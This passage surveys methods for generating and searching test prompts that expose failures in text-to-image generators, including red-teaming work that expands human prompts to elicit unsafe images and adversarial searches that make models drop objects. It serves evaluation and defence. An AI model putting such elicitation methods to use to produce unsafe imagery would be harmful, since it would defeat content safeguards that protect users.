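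The comparison also favours MultiMon somewhat. Its two prompts often differ by only a word or two, so a small flaw can make an image seem to match the wrong prompt. The baseline's prompts describe different scenes, such as a woman painting a landscape and a landscape painting on a wall, so even a flawed image will usually match the right prompt better. The raters also thought about 9% of MultiMon's pairs described identical pictures. Even if all of those were counted as failures, removing them would only lower the failure rate to 71 out of 91, or 78%. The gap between the two methods is probably too wide for these problems to explain.

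A tester can also steer MultiMon towards a subject by adding a sentence to the instruction. When Tong and colleagues asked for examples about self-driving cars, 95.0% of the new pairs were relevant and 74.6% passed the threshold.

### Whether current generators still use CLIP

MultiMon's search makes the most sense for generators that depend on CLIP, and many newer ones don't. According to *GRAN-TED* (2025), early systems commonly used CLIP or T5, a text model from Google, while newer ones increasingly add large language models or use them instead. The table gives examples from *oboro* (2025), *Large Language Models are Universal Reasoners for Visual Generation* (2026) and *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think* (Spingarn, Cohen and colleagues, 2026).

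| Generator | Text encoder | Role of CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 and XL | CLIP | Main encoder |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | T5 and two versions of CLIP | Works alongside T5 |
| FLUX.1 | T5 and CLIP | Adds one summary of the whole prompt |
| FLUX.2 | Mistral or Qwen3, both language models | None |
| Qwen-Image | Qwen, a language model | None |
| Lumina-Image 2.0 | Gemma 2, a language model | None |

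The table covers only models with published designs, so it doesn't show which text encoders OpenAI, Google and Midjourney use in their current products. The move away from CLIP seems likely to continue. *i1* (2026) compared text encoders for a new open generator, and T5Gemma, a successor to T5, did better than the CLIP-style encoders.

The image model also interprets more of the prompt itself than MultiMon assumes. Spingarn and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX.1 schnell and FLUX.2 klein with embeddings that preserved each word and its position but contained no information about the rest of the prompt. They made these by averaging each word's embeddings across unrelated sentences that had the same word in the same position. The resulting images were about as good as ordinary ones, even for prompts such as "a white box on a black box", where word order determines which box is on top.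 Spingarn and colleagues conclude that the image model works out much of the sentence structure from the words and their order.

This weakens the inference from similar embeddings to similar pictures. Even when two prompts have nearly the same embedding, a good image model may respond to the small difference between them. A generator can also fail on two prompts that its encoder separates clearly, and a search of the encoder would miss that failure. Such failures are probably common, since *Large Language Models are Universal Reasoners for Visual Generation* notes that mistakes with counts, positions and attributes persist in generators with stronger encoders.

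MultiMon is still useful as a source of ideas. In the conference version of their paper, Tong and colleagues report that it also found failures in generators without CLIP. A tester could also run the search on a generator's own encoder, if that encoder is public, but would have to choose a new similarity threshold.

### Expanding prompts that people wrote

Human prompts that have already caused failures are another good starting point. In *From Seed to Harvest*, Quaye, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) used such prompts to test for safety failures, in which an innocent-looking prompt leads to an unsafe image. They chose 1,000 prompts from a public crowdsourcing project, 250 for each of four kinds of harm, and took them from as many different people as possible.

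The contributors had also explained how their prompts worked. From these notes, Quaye and colleagues derived seven writing instructions, such as moving the scene to another part of the world or changing who is in it. For each combination of human prompt and instruction, four language models wrote five variants each. An encoder then turned the 20 variants into embeddings, a clustering algorithm sorted them into four groups, and one variant from each group went into the final set.

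Each human prompt therefore led to 7 × 20 = 140 variants, of which 7 × 4 = 28 were kept. This would have made 28,000 new prompts, but the language models refused some requests, which left 27,650. The expansion took about 12 hours of computing, whereas collecting the human prompts had taken months.

They compared this mixed set with the human prompts and with two sets for which the language models received less input. One was written from human prompts without a writing instruction, and the other from an instruction without a human prompt. Three programs checked the images. NudeNet detects nudity, Stable Diffusion's safety filter compares each image with 17 sensitive concepts, and Q16 covers inappropriate content more broadly.

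| Prompt set | Flagged by NudeNet | Flagged by the safety filter | Flagged by Q16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human prompts | 41.1% | 15.4% | 18.4% |
| Machine-written from human prompts only | 40.0% | 3.0% | 16.7% |
| Machine-written from instructions only | 51.4% | 1.5% | 12.5% |
| Mixed: human prompts and instructions | 30.8% | 36.3% | 11.7% |

The best set depends on the program used. The instructions alone gave the highest rate under NudeNet and the lowest under the safety filter, which suggests that the language models kept writing prompts that led to one kind of failure. Quaye and colleagues consider the mixed set the most consistent. That seems too favorable, since it has the lowest rate of the four under two of the three programs. Averaged over all three, the mixed set's rate is 26.3%, close to the 25.0% for the human prompts.

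The human prompts also had an advantage because their images were ones that people had submitted to the project as unsafe, while the machine-written sets were judged on whatever the generators produced. New images from the human prompts would probably have included more harmless ones. Each of the three programs still flagged fewer than half of the submitted images.

The mixed set clearly produced more failures. Five generators each generated one image per prompt, over 138,000 in total, and NudeNet flagged about 42,600 of them. Someone who wants examples of a failure to study may reasonably accept a lower failure rate to get that many.

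### Measuring how varied a set is

Quaye and colleagues also wanted prompts about more parts of the world, so they counted the places that each set mentions. A simple count can mislead, because a set might mention Paris a thousand times and fifty other places once each. They therefore also calculated Shannon entropy, which takes into account how evenly the mentions are spread. If there are n places and place number i receives a share p_i of all mentions, the entropy is

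H = −(p_1 log₂ p_1 + p_2 log₂ p_2 + … + p_n log₂ p_n).

The effective number of places, 2^H, is easier to interpret. It is the number of equally common places that would give the same entropy.

Suppose two sets have eight prompts each, and every prompt mentions Paris, Lagos, Lima or Seoul. In the first set, each city appears twice, so every share is 1/4. The entropy is 2 and the effective number is 2² = 4. In the second set, Paris appears five times and the other cities once each. The entropy is

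H = −(5/8 × log₂ 5/8 + 3 × 1/8 × log₂ 1/8) ≈ 0.42 + 1.13 = 1.55,

and the effective number is 2^1.55, or about 2.9. Both sets mention four cities, but the second is only about as varied as a set with three equally common ones.

The same conversion works for the published entropies:

| Prompt set | Different places | Entropy | Effective number of places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human prompts | 58 | 5.28 | 39 |
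| Machine-written from human prompts only | 186 | 6.34 | 81 |
| Machine-written from instructions only | 130 | 5.99 | 64 |
| Mixed: human prompts and instructions | 535 | 7.48 | 179 |

The mixed set mentions nine times as many places as the human prompts, but its effective number of places is less than five times as high because many of them are rare. Some of the increase is unsurprising, since the mixed set has almost 28 times as many prompts and one of its seven instructions was to use places from different continents. The models given only a human prompt had no such instruction and still doubled the effective number. However, their instructions called for three new prompts per human prompt, so the larger number of prompts may have helped there too. Comparing random samples of equal size from each set would be fairer.

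Entropy also measures variety only in the features that the tester counted. A set of prompts like "a wedding in Paris" and "a wedding in Lagos", covering 500 cities, would score very well on places but be useless for testing whether a generator can draw the right number of objects. For that purpose, the tester could instead calculate the entropy of the objects, numbers and sentence patterns.

### Writing from a specification

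A tester can control what the prompt set covers by specifying the content of each prompt and leaving only the wording to the language model. *DynT2I-Eval* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes the content from about 14,850 detailed image descriptions and splits each one into six dimensions: subject, logical constraints, environment, lighting and atmosphere, camera and composition, and medium and format. The logical constraints are the parts that generators tend to get wrong, such as counts and positions.

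To test whether images match their prompts, the program samples one subject, one logical constraint and one detail from the other four dimensions. The constraint depends on the prompt's difficulty tier, which the program picks at random from four equally likely tiers.

| Tier | Constraints |
|---|---|
| Easy | Mainly attributes of objects, and actions or states |
| Medium | The same, plus counts and short written text |
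| Hard | Mainly positions, counts and short written text |
| Hard long-text | Long written text only |

Wang and colleagues' difficulty tiers differ mostly in the kind of constraint, so they depend on the researchers' judgement of what generators struggle with. In GenEval 2, large prompts are harder because they contain more atoms.

A language model then turns the chosen parts into a natural description. The program also produces a checklist of four to six yes-or-no questions from the same parts. One hard prompt describes a flower bed with a recycling bin to its left. The checklist for this prompt includes questions about whether the bin is on the left, whether its lid is blue and whether the word "recycle" is visible.

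The parts can form trillions of combinations, so each round of testing can use new prompts, which makes it pointless for a developer to memorise old ones. To test how much a developer could gain by tuning a generator to one set of prompts, Wang and colleagues tried 26 combinations of settings for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and picked the one that scored best on 500 prompts. On three new sets of 500, it ranked 23rd, 21st and 22nd of the 26.

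They see this as an argument for refreshing the prompts, but it also suggests caution about small sets. All four sets came from the same program, so a combination that wins on one and does badly on the other three probably won largely because of the particular 500 prompts in that set.

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *APT*, leave even the specification to language models. Their system trains an image generator on its own weaknesses, and before the training begins, a component called the evaluation set generation agent writes the test that will reveal them. It works in three steps:

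1. A language model divides ten broad categories, such as humans, food and graphic design, into narrower ones and then into single items. "Human" leads to "occupation", for instance, and then to "doctor".
2. The program randomly picks one to four requirements for each item, such as a count, a colour or a position. GPT-4.1 then writes prompts of 30 to 60 words that meet all of them.
3. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, reads each finished prompt and writes up to ten criteria for judging the image.

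The resulting set contains 2,609 prompts and their criteria. One prompt describes two cream-coloured puppies side by side on a steel examination table, and its criteria cover the puppies' coat colour, number and position.

To test this set, Zhang and colleagues replaced it with the prompts from each of two existing benchmarks, retrained the generators, and averaged each generator's scores on five benchmarks. The generator Lens scored 71.3 with their own set, 70.9 with the prompts from OneIG, a broad benchmark, and 66.5 with those from the original GenEval, which covers only six narrow tasks. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium scored 57.9, 57.2 and 50.1 with the same three sets. A broad set therefore gave a much more useful diagnosis than a narrow one, but whether a machine had written it made little difference. The experiment measures the benefit for training, which is only indirect evidence of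 how well the prompts reveal failures.

APT and DynT2I-Eval write their questions at different points, and each choice has a drawback. APT bases its criteria on the finished prompt. If GPT-4.1 leaves a required count out of the prompt, the criteria will omit it too, and the image will be judged fairly on a prompt that no longer tests counting. DynT2I-Eval bases its questions on the original parts, so the missing count would still be on the checklist, and the generator could fail for leaving out something that wasn't in the prompt.

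### How machine-written sets go wrong

Language models repeat themselves. GPT-4's examples for one of MultiMon's patterns include a landscape with and without a river, a sky with and without clouds, and a playground with and without children. These three pairs test nearly the same thing, so 82 pairs like them provide less information than 82 separate tests would.

Zhang and colleagues tell the model to avoid repetition, but this can only help within a single request, because the model has no access to its output from other requests. Quaye and colleagues write 20 variants of each human prompt and keep four dissimilar ones. This is more reliable, but it compares only variants of the same prompt, so similar human prompts can still produce near-duplicates. Wang and colleagues use a program to search the whole output for stock phrases.

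Prompts can repeat material even when the number of possible combinations is huge. The long-text tier of DynT2I-Eval supplies a quarter of the prompts but has only 621 pieces of text. In a run of 10,000 prompts, each text would appear about four times, with a different subject and setting each time.

Language models also tend to suggest failures that are already well known. Homonyms, or words with two meanings, are a familiar problem, and GPT-4 listed them as a weakness of CLIP both with and without the mined pairs. But only one of the 82 pairs it wrote to demonstrate this weakness passed the threshold. This doesn't contradict the double images that Rassin and colleagues found, because those come from a single prompt with an ambiguous word, while MultiMon searches for two prompts that CLIP confuses.

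Repeating the check without mined pairs would tell us less today. The training data of newer language models probably describes all 14 patterns, perhaps in the MultiMon paper itself, so these models could list the patterns without learning anything from the examples. The better test of a suggested pattern is whether new prompts written from it cause failures.

Finally, the prompts can drift away from the pattern they are supposed to test, depending largely on which language model writes them. Tong and colleagues gave GPT-4's description of the time pattern to two other models. With Claude, 97.0% of the new pairs passed the threshold, about the same as with GPT-4, but with the weaker GPT-3.5 only 4.2% did. For the quantity pattern, none of GPT-3.5's pairs passed, so anyone relying on that model would have wrongly concluded that CLIP had no trouble with quantities.

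Drift can be hard to spot because each prompt looks sensible by itself. For the pattern about actions and states, GPT-4 wrote "A dog barking at the mailman" and "A dog sleeping on the porch". Only the action should change, but the second prompt also drops the mailman and adds a porch. If a generator gets one of these prompts wrong, the pair doesn't show that the action was the reason. A tighter pair would be "A dog barking on the porch" and "A dog sleeping on the porch".

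Checklists can also diverge from their prompts. One published DynT2I-Eval example asks for a close-up of a red frog's toes with light tan colouring on them, but the first question on its checklist is whether the toes are red. A generator that follows the prompt and draws tan toes on a red frog could therefore fail the test.

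## Searching for failures with feedback from the image generator

Templates and language models can produce a whole set of test prompts before the generator draws anything. Such a set spends as many images on easy prompts as on hard ones. A search saves images by using each result to choose what to try next, in a loop of four steps:

1. Propose a test prompt.
2. Draw several images from it.
3. Judge whether the images match the prompt.
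4. Use the judgements to choose the next prompt.

Suppose a generator draws dogs well but usually fails on "a jumping dog". In a fixed set of prompts, the next one might be unrelated, such as "a wooden chair". A search program could instead try "a jumping cat" to test whether the problem is jumping, and "a running dog" to test whether it is dogs in motion. Search programs differ mostly in how they choose the next prompt and in who or what judges the images.

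### How FailureAtlas searches a tree of prompts

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran this loop on millions of images in *FailureAtlas*. Their program combines 758 objects with 437 attributes, including colours, materials, art styles and weather. A language model drafted both lists, and the researchers added common words from photo captions and an older benchmark. They used general words such as "tower" rather than names such as "Eiffel Tower". The lists covered about 90% of the objects and attributes in two benchmarks that weren't used to make them.

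The program arranges its prompts as nodes in a tree with three layers. The top layer has the objects alone, the next adds one attribute to each object, and the last adds another. For example, "a dog" leads to "a jumping dog", which leads to "a red jumping dog". A prompt can have only one attribute from each category, so a dog can't be both big and small, and a language model rules out implausible pairs. These two limits reduce the tree from about 72.5 million nodes to about 7.36 million.

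For each node it visits, the program generates 25 images. Qwen2-VL-72B, a language model that can also read images, judges them by answering one multiple-choice question about the object and one about each attribute. The wrong options are similar words from the lists. The node's success rate is the share of all these answers that match the prompt. If the rate is below 0.8, the node's combination of object and attributes counts as an error slice. Some borderline nodes will fall below 0.8 by chance.

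Averaging over answers makes the test more lenient for longer prompts. An object alone has 25 answers, of which 20 must be right, so the object can be wrong in at most 5 images. An object with two attributes has 75 answers, of which 60 must be right. If the object and one attribute are always correct, the other attribute can be wrong in 15 of the 25 images and the node still passes.

Visiting every node would take 184 million images, so the program skips most of the tree. When a node fails, a pruning rule removes every longer prompt that contains it. If the generator can't draw a dog, the program never tests a jumping dog. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, this reduced the third layer to 4.2% of its full size. Pruning also makes the results easier to read, because the program reports the shortest failing prompt instead of the thousands of longer ones that contain it.

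The rule assumes that adding an attribute never makes a prompt easier. Chen and colleagues give the exception of "a red strawberry", which can be easier to draw than "a strawberry" because the extra word removes some ambiguity. They consider such cases rare and argue that a failure on the plain strawberry is worth reporting anyway. In a later check on 1,000 error slices from SDXL Turbo, more than 98% of the prompts one step further down also failed.

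The scoring can produce the same exception without any change in the pictures. Suppose 17 of 25 images for "a strawberry" show a strawberry and the other eight show a different red fruit. The success rate is 68%, so the node fails. If "a red strawberry" produces the same 25 pictures, the judge will mark 17 answers about the fruit and 25 about the colour as correct. The success rate is then 42 out of 50, or 84%, so the node passes.

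Within each layer, the program also tries to visit the likely failures first. It can do this because failures cluster; a generator that fails on one large movement for some object often fails on others for the same object. A small neural network predicts the success rate from the embeddings of the object and attributes, and learns from the new results after every 10,000 nodes.

With this predictor, the program found the first 10,000 error slices in the third layer for Stable Diffusion 1.5 after visiting about 12,500 nodes, and 50,000 after about 65,000. Of all the nodes it visited in that layer, 44% were error slices, so finding as many in random order would have taken about 22,700 and 113,600 nodes. The predictor therefore made the search about 1.8 times as fast, which is consistent with the rough doubling that Chen and colleagues report.

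### Why the better generator has more error slices

The full search covered Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the newer SDXL Turbo.

| Layer | Stable Diffusion 1.5: nodes visited | Error slices | SDXL Turbo: nodes visited | Error slices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object alone | 758 | 162 (21.3%) | 758 | 91 (12.0%) |
| One attribute | 134,816 | 113,418 (84.1%) | 150,170 | 108,111 (72.0%) |
| Two attributes | 303,893 | 133,850 (44.0%) | 889,487 | 331,740 (37.3%) |
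| Total | 439,467 | 247,430 (56.3%) | 1,040,415 | 439,942 (42.3%) |

SDXL Turbo has 78% more error slices, although it failed on fewer objects and on a smaller share of the nodes in every layer. The pruning rule causes this. A generator that can't draw a dog gets one error slice for dogs, because the search stops there, while a better one that draws plain dogs but fails on five kinds gets five. Chen and colleagues therefore warn against comparing the totals.

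Counting the prompts that passed gives a fairer comparison. Stable Diffusion 1.5 passed 21,398 prompts with one attribute, and SDXL Turbo passed 42,059. With two attributes, they passed 170,043 and 557,747. If the prompts skipped by the pruning rule would indeed have failed, these counts cover the same tree for both generators, and SDXL Turbo is clearly ahead. Because it passed more prompts in the second layer, SDXL Turbo also had almost three times as many to try in the third. The increase was probably that large because each attribute that passes can be combined with all the others that passed.

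For Stable Diffusion 1.5, the share of failures falls from 84% in the second layer to 44% in the third, even though two attributes are no easier to draw than one. A prompt reaches the third layer only if the shorter prompts inside it passed, so the hardest objects and attributes have already dropped out. Long prompts are also scored more leniently, which probably adds to the fall. None of these percentages is a failure rate for the whole tree, because the program chose the nodes based on earlier results.

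### What the search costs, and the link to training data

At 25 images per node, the search of Stable Diffusion 1.5 took about 11 million images and the search of SDXL Turbo about 26 million. If each image took one second on a single processor, the smaller search would run for 127 days. Searching a stronger generator would take more images, because fewer nodes fail early and the program can skip less of the tree. For two newer generators, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo and FLUX.1-dev, Chen and colleagues present only selected cases, such as requests for a pink tomato that often produced a red one and requests for a square camera that rarely produced the right shape.

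They describe the cost as substantial but say that it mainly served to demonstrate the method, and that most testers need only some of the failures. A tester with an old generator might not need the predictor. In the second layer for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 84% of nodes failed, so testing about 11,900 nodes in random order would have found 10,000 error slices and required around 300,000 images.

Chen and colleagues also looked for a cause in the training data. They counted how often each object and attribute appeared in a random sample of one million examples from LAION-2B-en, the collection on which Stable Diffusion 1.5 was trained. On average, the ones that the generator drew badly were rarer.

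This correlation has other possible explanations. Rare things may also be harder to draw, perhaps because they have complicated shapes. The judge may also have seen few pictures of them, which would make it wrongly reject more correct images. The generator also failed on some frequent words, including "badminton" and "sensor". Chen and colleagues say that adding more data might not fully fix a failure. A direct test would be to add pictures of some rare objects but not others to the training data, retrain the generator, and check whether only the chosen objects improved.

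### Searching with people as judges

*Interactive Visual Assessment for Text-to-Image Generation Models* (Mi, Tang and colleagues, 2024) introduces DyEval. DyEval also builds a tree, but its nodes are topics and people judge the images. A tester chooses a starting topic, such as "spatial relationships". A language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, writes five prompts about it, the generator draws four images for each, and the tester marks each image as a pass or a fail. The language model then uses the results to suggest three narrower topics.

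In one run on Stable Diffusion 3, the language model used the generator's results to choose new topics. After the generator failed on a cat and a mouse, the language model suggested "size comparison and scaling". Under that topic, the generator succeeded with mountains and villages but failed with whales and ships, so the language model next suggested "relative size comparison with animals". A list of topics written in advance would be unlikely to include one that specific.

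When a prompt fails, DyEval can look for the smallest part that causes the failure. A language model turns the prompt into a list of objects, attributes and relations, splits the list in half, and writes a new prompt from each half. If a half fails, the program splits it again. For example, if the prompt is "a black cat in a kimono and a white dog under an umbrella" and only the cat half fails, the next prompts could be "a black cat" and "a cat in a kimono". If both halves pass, the failure must depend on something from each, so the program keeps one half whole and adds back pieces of the other. Mi and colleagues found that culturally specific words such as "kimono" triggered some of the failures.

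The DyEval study tested four versions of Stable Diffusion with 23 participants. Each complete tree had 13 topics and 65 prompts. For comparison, the same language model wrote 65 prompts directly, without seeing any results. With the same number of images, DyEval found up to 2.56 times as many failures, with the largest gain on Stable Diffusion 1.5.

Feedback may not explain all of DyEval's advantage. Its prompts came from a tree of increasingly narrow topics, while the other prompts came straight from the starting topic. Narrow topics could lead to more unusual prompts even without feedback. A third set of prompts, written from a tree of topics but without feedback, would separate the two effects.

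Mi and colleagues also found that a narrower topic was not always harder than the one above it. Pruning in FailureAtlas relies on the assumption that adding a word to a prompt always makes it harder, although this is a smaller change than moving to a new topic. DyEval doesn't need such an assumption because the tester can continue to narrower topics below one that failed. In the experiments, participants explored every branch regardless of its pass rate.

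A tree needs 260 judgements, which one person can make in a sitting. FailureAtlas made millions of judgements, more than any tester could pay people to make. Wang and colleagues say that DyEval's dependence on people severely limits its scale. But people can apply criteria that are hard to automate, such as whether body language conveys emotional distance.

### Letting one model write and score

MT2IE, short for Multimodal Text-to-Image Eval, replaces the person with a language model that can read images. In Chen, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Modal Language Models as Text-to-Image Model Evaluators*, this one model, Llava-v1.6-34b, both writes the prompts and scores the images. The score is the probability it assigns to "yes" when asked whether the image shows the prompt. In the adaptive version, the score decides how the next prompt should change:

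| Score of the last image | Next prompt |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | Half as complex |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | One or two terms fewer |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | Reworded, but equally complex |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | One or two terms more |
| 0.8 to 1 | At least two terms more |

One run started with knives and forks leaning against each other on a table, which scored 0.91. The model added a white tablecloth and a vase of flowers, then a bowl of fruit and a cat, and the scores stayed above 0.8. When it added a bird perched on the tablecloth, the score fell to 0.39. It then removed the bird, the cat and the fruit together, and the score returned to 0.91.

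This looks like a failure involving the bird, but the run isn't enough to confirm it. The language model removed three things at once, although its instructions called for removing only one or two, and each prompt has only one image. Removing only the bird and generating several images per prompt would have been more informative.

The main result from Chen, Ross and colleagues is that just 20 prompts ranked eight generators in nearly the same order as 1,600 human-written prompts did. The two rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.857, which means they agreed on the order of 26 of the 28 pairs of generators.

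But these 20 prompts came from a simpler version of MT2IE, which makes each prompt harder than the last regardless of the scores, so the saving doesn't depend on feedback. The baseline was 20 random prompts from the human-written set, scored with a similar method. Their correlation was −0.64, so they reversed 23 of the 28 pairs. A random sample should usually agree at least a little with the set it comes from, so the comparison probably makes MT2IE look better than it is.

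The adaptive version also gave a ranking close to the one from 1,600 prompts. Since every generator received its own prompts, Chen, Ross and colleagues multiplied each score by the prompt's difficulty, which they estimated from its grammatical complexity. A score of 0.6 on a prompt of difficulty 2 therefore counts for more (1.2) than a score of 0.9 on a prompt of difficulty 1 (0.9).

Grammatical complexity is a poor guide to how hard a prompt is to draw. Generators often get "seven cups" wrong even though it is grammatically simple, while a long description of an ordinary beach may be easy. The correction also partly predetermines the result, because generators that do well get longer prompts, which earn a larger multiplier.

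### Searching inside the generator

FailureAtlas, DyEval and MT2IE need only the generator's images. *Discovering Failure Modes of Text-guided Diffusion Models via Adversarial Search* (Liu, Kortylewski and colleagues, 2023) introduces SAGE, which also uses the generator's internal calculations. SAGE starts with a prompt such as "a photo of a cat" and looks for changes that make the cat disappear from the image. The combined output of a group of image classifiers measures how clearly the image shows a cat.

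SAGE relies on gradients, which measure how a tiny change to an input would change the judge's score. This is straightforward for numbers, but nobody can change the word "cat" by a tiny amount. SAGE therefore works on the next word's embedding:

1. A language model, LLaMA, suggests words that could continue the prompt.
2. The program adjusts an artificial embedding step by step to lower the cat score, while keeping it near the embedding of a suggested word.
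3. It adds the nearest suggested word to the prompt.
4. It repeats this up to ten times, or until the sentence is complete.

The search found that some verbs make Stable Diffusion 2.1 leave out an animal. The generator usually drew both animals for "a photo of a cat and fish", but 97% of images had no cat when "fighting" replaced "and". The cat was also missing from 96% of images when the prompt had a cat "tracking" a bear, and from 66% when it had a cat "chasing" a dog. Each pair of prompts also works as a controlled test, since only one word changes.

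For each prompt it found, the program drew 100 new images and counted a search as successful if more than 10% of them failed. People who checked the images found that 59.8% of searches on Stable Diffusion 2.1 succeeded, compared with 6.4% for a simpler search that also used LLaMA. On average, 67.5% of the images from successful searches were failures. On DeepFloyd IF, which has a stronger text encoder, 52.1% of searches succeeded.

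SAGE can also keep the prompt fixed and search for starting noise that makes the image generator fail. The gradient normally shrinks to almost nothing as it passes back through hundreds of denoising steps, so SAGE adds a temporary shortcut from the starting noise to a later step. For the prompt "a photo of a cat", it found noise that produced a distorted cat, or a suitable background with no cat. Nearby noise gave similar distortions, so these failures occupy whole regions of the possible starting noise. This fits with the good and bad seeds found by Li et al. and Grimal et al.

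Failures of this kind also happen without a search. For objects that SAGE had identified as weak points, Stable Diffusion 2.1 produced unrelated images from ordinary random noise 2.7% of the time, compared with 9.2% for version 1.5 and 50.5% for GLIDE, an older OpenAI generator.

A third kind of search adds an artificial embedding that matches no real word. One such embedding turned "a photo of a cat" into a picture of a car every time. This shows that the text input can be fragile, but no user could type such an embedding. SAGE also needs gradients, so it only works on generators whose weights are available, which rules out the commercial image tools of OpenAI, Google and Midjourney.

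### How a search exploits its judge

A search for images that the judge marks as failures can turn up the judge's mistakes as well as the generator's. Liu and colleagues ran into this problem early. When they searched with ordinary classifiers, most of the failures they found were correct pictures in an unusual style or texture that the classifiers didn't recognise. They added a classifier that uses only the outlines of objects and is less sensitive to style. In a comparison of 40 searches with and without it, the number of genuine failures rose from 13 (32.5%) to 31 (77.5%).

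The problem gets worse as generators improve. Suppose a generator fails on 1 prompt in 1,000, and the judge wrongly reports a failure on another 5 in 1,000. In a random sample, the judge's errors raise the measured failure rate from 0.1% to 0.6%, which is still low. But if a search collects reported failures, five out of six will be false. The predictor in FailureAtlas could add to this, because it learns from the judge's answers and will send the search towards prompts on which the judge is often wrong. That judge agreed with people on 96% of objects but only about 85% of attributes.

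The prompts themselves can also get worse under pressure. Plitsis, Bouritsas and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search*, looked for neutral prompts that make a generator draw mostly men or mostly women. A language model writes each prompt word by word. At every step the program scores the possible continuations by

log P(prompt) + λ × log(average probability that the images show the chosen gender).

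The first part favours natural sentences that follow the instruction to stay neutral. The second part, weighted by λ, comes from small classifiers that read the generator's internal activity.

This search showed that small details in a prompt can affect the gender of the people in the images. In one example, adding "with intense focus" to a prompt about a scientist raised the share of men from 65% to 95%. But a higher λ also led to more prompts that revealed the gender, which Plitsis and colleagues then had to remove because a prompt that mentions a man can't test whether the generator assumes one. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, raising λ from 10 to 100 increased the share of men from 76% to 91%, and the share of revealing prompts from 2% to 17%. For a version that other researchers had trained to be less biased, the share of men rose from 64% to 76%, and the share of revealing prompts from 0%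 to 22%.

A search can also get stuck on one weakness. Reinforcement learning, which several groups have used to find failures, trains a model to repeat whatever earns it a reward. *Failures Are Fated, But Can Be Faded* (2024) used it to map the failures of large vision and language models. In *LLM-Assisted Red Teaming of Diffusion Models*, Sagar, Taparia and Senanayake (2024) extended the method to image generators, using rewards from a language model.

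*Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL* (Jain, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measures the problem most clearly, though in models that read images rather than draw them. The researchers trained one model to ask another questions about photographs. The questioning model earned a reward for each valid question that the other answered wrongly, and the reward was larger if the question differed in meaning from earlier successes and began with less common words. For example, if a question's first two words had already appeared nine times, the part of the reward for wording fell to a tenth of its full value.

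| Reward for variety | Valid questions answered wrongly | Different skills tested |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 108 |
| Meaning only | 56.5% | 118 |
| Meaning and wording | 47.6% | 126 |

The model had its highest success rate without the rewards for variety, but it achieved this by repeating a few kinds of question, such as ones beginning "How many". With both rewards, its rate was lower but still beat that of the best method without reinforcement learning, which found wrong answers to 39.9% of its questions. Jain and colleagues therefore consider the search with both rewards better, despite its lower rate. The same reasoning applies to image generators, because a program that finds a hundred ways to ask for seven cups has found only one failure, even though its success rate is high.

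In APT, Zhang and colleagues use a similar loop to write training prompts. In one version of their instructions, they guard against this narrowing by telling the language model to aim most new prompts at the generator's weaknesses, but to include some that the generator handles unevenly and a few that it already handles well.

### Choosing between an adaptive and a fixed test

Adaptive tests usually find more failures for the same number of images. It is also harder to train a generator to pass them, because a developer can't know in advance which prompts a search will reach. Adaptive tests suit a developer who wants to know what to repair in one generator.

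A fixed set is better for comparing generators or checking whether a new version has improved. When two generators get the same prompts, a difference in their scores can't come from one having an easier test. Anyone can rerun the set later, and people can check the prompts and correct the judge's mistakes once instead of before each use. But developers can tune their generators to a public set, and it can become too easy, as GenEval did.

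Wang and colleagues argue in DynT2I-Eval that scores can't be compared directly when the prompts change from round to round. Their program therefore writes new prompts by fixed rules and gives the same 15 to two generators at a time. The judge picks the better image for each prompt or calls a tie, and a generator wins the round if its share of wins, counting ties as half, is above 58%. Eight wins and two ties are just enough, at 9 out of 15, or 60%. The results determine which generators are compared next but don't affect the prompts. A new generator's rating settles after about 30 rounds, or 450 images. This method keeps the comparison fair and the prompts new, but it gives up the main benefit of a search, which is following a failure to its cause.

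Testers can also use a search to build a fixed set of prompts, but the set will be biased against the generator used in the search. Suppose two generators, A and B, each fail on a tenth of all prompts, and their failures are unrelated. If a search collects 100 prompts on which A always fails, B will fail on about 10 of them and look ten times better, although the two are equally good. Searching both generators and taking 100 prompts from each search makes the comparison fair, since each generator will then fail on about 110 of the 200 prompts. Rerunning the prompts with new seeds would then show which failures recur, and a judge not used in the search could catch some of the images wrongly marked as failures.

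## Checking that generated prompts are valid tests

A program that writes thousands of test prompts will also write some bad ones. A prompt is a valid test if a failed image means the generator made a mistake, not that the prompt or its checking questions were flawed. The table lists five requirements, with one example that meets each and one that doesn't.

| Requirement | Meets it | Doesn't meet it |
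|---|---|---|
| Someone could draw it | "A castle" | "History" |
| A competent reader knows what a correct image must show | "A glass of red wine next to a candle" | A sentence about wine flavours that "tantalized the palate" |
| It isolates the suspected cause | "Bats flying above a baseball stadium", with "football" in the control prompt | The same prompt, with "a bat asleep in a cave" as the control |
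| Its checking questions are right | "A bridge with no cars on it", with the question "Is the bridge free of cars?" | The same prompt, with the question "Are there cars?" and "yes" as the correct answer |
| It doesn't repeat another prompt | "Five dogs on a beach", in a set that has "three dogs on a beach" | "A beach with three dogs", in the same set |

Kamath and colleagues contrast their templates with a machine-written prompt, the wine sentence. A full glass, a delighted drinker and a cellar of old bottles would all be reasonable pictures of it. A judge model will still mark each image right or wrong, and those marks will go into the failure rate.

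Odd scenes, such as the metal flamingos in GenEval 2, can still be fair tests. *Evaluating Semantic Variation in Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2024) accepts even scenes that make sense only in a fictional world, as long as people can picture them. *InfiHall-Bench* (2026) is stricter, instructing a language model to write prompts that are "hard but fair" and to avoid rare concepts and unnatural situations. That probably makes the images easier to judge, but it would exclude many of the GenEval 2 prompts. A language model may not follow its instructions, so the prompts still need checking.

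Programs can do some of this checking. *IPV-Bench* (2026), which uses prompts for turning photographs into videos, has a program score each candidate prompt on how well it fits the photograph, how readable it is, and how much it differs from the two other candidates for the same photograph. People review any candidate that misses a threshold. This saves a lot of reading but catches only the defects the scores measure. The wine sentence, for example, is fluent, so it would probably pass a readability check.

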